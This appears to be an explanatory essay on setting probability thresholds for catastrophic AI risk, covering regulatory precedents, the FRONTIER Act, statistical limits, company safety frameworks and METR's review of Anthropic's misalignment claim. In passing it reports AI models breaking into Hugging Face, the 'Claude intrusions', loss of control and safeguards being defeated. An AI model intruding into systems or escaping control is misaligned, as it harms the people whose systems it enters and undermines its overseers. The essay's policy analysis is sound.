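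Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable probability of even moderate disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limit for an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A government could therefore find precedents for limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

### Numbers proposed for AI

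Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked AI companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in 100 million. His comments, published with the Future of Life Institute's safety index in December 2025, compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors, though it is 100 times stricter than the American limit on large radioactive releases. But if losing control meant the death of everyone, his limit would be 8,000 times looser than the gentler curve in the table. Russell's number is best read as a demonstration of how far companies are from any normal safety standard. He noted that the companies themselves had put the risk at one in ten or higher.

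Instead of proposing a single number, Raman and colleagues, also at Berkeley, advise governments and companies to limit the probability of each intolerable outcome according to its severity, as an F-N curve does. They also advise leaving a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain. They would require developers to show that their models are safe, so that regulators don't have to prove that a model is dangerous.

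The fullest treatment of risk thresholds is by Koessler and colleagues, who were at the Centre for the Governance of AI when they wrote it. They see several advantages. One is that deaths or dollars can serve as a common unit for different dangers, so a government can be equally strict about biological and cyber risks. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a company could easily be strict about one danger and lax about another without noticing. Another is that a company that has set its limit in advance can't decide that an alarming estimate is acceptable after seeing it. Like other performance-based rules, risk thresholds also leave developers free to choose their safeguards.

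The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in national defenses. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. With so much uncertainty, a company can easily do this by choosing favorable assumptions at every step, and still appear rigorous.

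They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies would use for most decisions. A risk estimate would be one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop. US nuclear regulators offer a partial precedent, since they use their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

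The advice is sound, but it passes some of the uncertainty on to the capability threshold. Take a limit that lets a model raise novices' success at laboratory tasks by five percentage points. To turn this into a risk, a regulator has to guess how many people a year attempt a biological attack, and how many of those who master the laboratory work would go on to cause mass deaths:

| Invented guesses | Attempts a year | Chance that laboratory success leads to mass deaths | Added yearly probability |
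|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1 in 200 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 1 in 20,000 |

The same five-point limit could be 100 times more dangerous under one set of guesses than the other. Both results are far above one in a million, so five points is probably too many for a government that wants a limit that strict.

### How to decide what is acceptable

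According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly copied thresholds from other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and applied it to shipping.

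Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits. A model that helped find a cure for a disease might earn its developer far less than the cure was worth to patients. A ratio based on revenue could also let a company accept more risk just by raising its prices.

Whatever the method, a government would have to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model, and possibly leaving out indirect effects such as harm to workers who lose their jobs. They would measure the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

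The period also affects which harms the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would fit a company's yearly planning, but it could exclude harm from a biological weapon that took three years to build.

### What American laws call a catastrophe

California's SB 53 sets the severity for a risk threshold but not the permitted probability. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks, and a one-in-a-million chance may or may not count as material. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. A company that volunteered a maximum probability could therefore be fined for exceeding it, while a promise to keep risk "acceptable" would make a fine much less likely.

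The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of catastrophe and goes a little further. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire licensed IVOs, the private verifiers that several states have considered. An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

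That test mentions probability but sets no ceiling on it, and the permitted risk grows with the benefits. Suppose that a model is worth $100 billion a year and might cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. US transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, which puts the cost of the disaster at $130 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of disaster was below:

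$100 billion / $130 billion ≈ 77%

The same arithmetic gives a limit of about one in a million for a disaster that killed all eight billion people. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and an IVO would presumably reject a model with a 77 percent chance of killing 10,000 people. But the IVO would have to rely on its own judgment to do so, because the model would pass a simple comparison of benefits and harm.

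Developers would also have to publish the "risk thresholds" they use to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability. Despite the name, these are closer to capability thresholds, and each developer would choose its own.

The bill's rules for verifiers are more lenient than those in Minnesota's. An IVO could keep its license after a model it had verified proved unacceptably risky, if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk.

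Six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee session on it in August. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. It may also have to compete with a separate bipartisan bill, whose outline three other members released on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,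 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose a country sets a ceiling of one in a million per year on the probability of an AI catastrophe and then goes ten years without one. At 95 percent confidence, the true risk could still be as high as 26 percent a year, since (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05. Showing that the risk was below one in a million would take about three million years without a catastrophe, by the rule of three.

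Counting each company separately doesn't help much. Ten companies with ten years each without a catastrophe would provide 100 company-years, which would lower the upper bound to about 3 percent per company per year. Even that bound assumes that the companies are independent and that the models are equally dangerous throughout, but a decade without a catastrophe from weaker models is little evidence about the risk from the next one.

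The ceiling would be just as hard to enforce. If a catastrophe occurred in the third year, the risk had almost certainly been above one in a million a year, because otherwise the chance of such an event within three years would have been at most about one in 330,000. A regulator could therefore prove a violation only after the disaster. By then, a fine would do little good, and a company that had caused a large enough disaster could not pay for the damage.

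Regulators could learn more from near misses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews faults at real plants and calculates how close each came to damaging the core. An AI regulator could do the same with cases like the Claude intrusions, asking what would have happened if the model had been more capable or the target had been a hospital. If there were ten cases a year and one in 1,000 such cases would be expected to end in catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent. The regulator could count the cases but would have to use judgment to estimate how many would end in catastrophe.

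Very small estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in 2010 in a paper on physics experiments. The argument behind an estimate may itself contain a mistake. Suppose that a developer's analysis puts the yearly risk at one in 100 million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the real risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is:

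0.999 × 0.00000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is then about one in a million, 100 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Lowering the calculated figure further would barely reduce the overall risk. To bring that risk below one in a million, the developer would have to make the analysis more trustworthy, for instance by getting rival teams to check it. A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw already seems optimistic for a field as young as AI safety.

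### Sharing out a national ceiling

The government also has to divide a national ceiling into limits for each company. If five developers equally share a yearly ceiling of one in a million, each may create a risk of one in five million a year, because the combined risk is very nearly the sum when probabilities are this small. When a sixth developer arrives, the government must cut everyone's share, refuse the newcomer or raise the ceiling, unless it has held part of the ceiling in reserve. A reserve would make the limits stricter for the existing companies from the start.

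Splitting the ceiling equally among companies is simple, but it would give a small company with one model as much permitted risk as a company with a billion users. Dividing it in proportion to users or revenue would let the largest companies impose the most risk on the public. A government could let companies trade their shares, as it does with pollution permits, so that the companies able to reduce risk most cheaply would do so. Unlike factory emissions, however, the risk that AI companies would be trading can't be measured.

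The US government avoids the problem for nuclear power by limiting the risk from each reactor instead of the risk for the whole country. The total risk allowed then rises with the number of reactors. With 94 reactors and a limit of one in 10,000 a year for each, the country would be allowed core damage about once a century, and with three times as many reactors, about three times a century. A limit per AI model would likewise allow more total risk whenever a company released another model, and companies release models far more often than utilities build reactors.

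The government would also have to decide whether to divide the ceiling among types of disaster. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The overall strictness stayed about the same, but an operator could accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas. A combined limit for AI would let a company put its effort where it reduced risk the most, but it would also let the company hide a serious biological risk behind a very low estimate for another type of disaster.

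Competitors make each share harder to define. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company may count only the risk it adds to what rivals already create, every company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. A national ceiling would also leave out foreign developers. An American limit of one in a million would do little to protect people in the United States if models from other countries added a risk of one in 1,000.

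### What companies say they will accept

Companies could make this easier by stating how much risk they take now, but hardly any have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score for defining how much risk a company would accept was Meta's 22 percent, followed by OpenAI's 16 and xAI's 13. Almost all the others scored below 10.

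Some frameworks describe outcomes in detail. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI refers to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the 12 combines a severity with a probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but doesn't make clear whether the company would release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing it. No company described how it had arrived at its risk tolerance, and none asked the public about it.

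Stelling and colleagues produced these scores at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. They graded written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. These caveats don't account for the missing probabilities, because anyone can check whether a document contains one.

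Anthropic has since described its risk in words rather than as a number, judging that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed the claim in October and agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and considered the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

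The disagreement would be easier to follow if "low" were defined numerically, since one person might use the word for a chance of one in 100 and another for one in ten million. METR's reason for agreeing will also soon stop applying, because the next models will be more capable. If a specialist reviewer with access to unpublished evidence can offer only a best guess about whether the risk is low, no regulator can certify that it is below one in a million.

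### Why a rough number may still be worth having

Defenders of risk thresholds can accept all of this and still want companies to write down a number. Companies already decide how much risk to take each time they release a model, and without a number they never have to give their reasons. Suppose that a developer and a critic each estimate the yearly chance that someone uses a model to cause a mass killing:

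| Step | Developer | Critic | Critic's figure compared with developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries | 10% | 50% | 5 times |
| It gets past the safeguards | 1% | 50% | 50 times |
| The attack then succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times |
| Yearly probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 400 | 2,500 times |

Neither total is very reliable. But the table shows that the developer and the critic disagree most about the safeguards, which testers can attack for a few weeks to see whose estimate is closer. If the developer had written only that the risk was low, and the critic that it was high, they would have had nothing to test. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different group of assessors, which would also make it harder for a company to adjust all the steps to get the total it wanted.

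NASA's space shuttle program shows both the danger and the value of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expect to lose only one. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

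NASA's managers had produced the kind of reassuringly low estimate that a legal ceiling would encourage. Because they had given a number, Feynman could show that it was far too low by comparing it with the engineers' figure and the history of rocket failures. The comparison would have been far more useful before the Challenger launch. An AI regulator could get some of that benefit by making developers publish forecasts both for a catastrophe and for more common events that could lead to one, such as someone defeating a model's safeguards. If a developer forecast two such failures a year and outsiders found 40, the regulator would have good reason to reject its one-in-a-million estimate for a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen.
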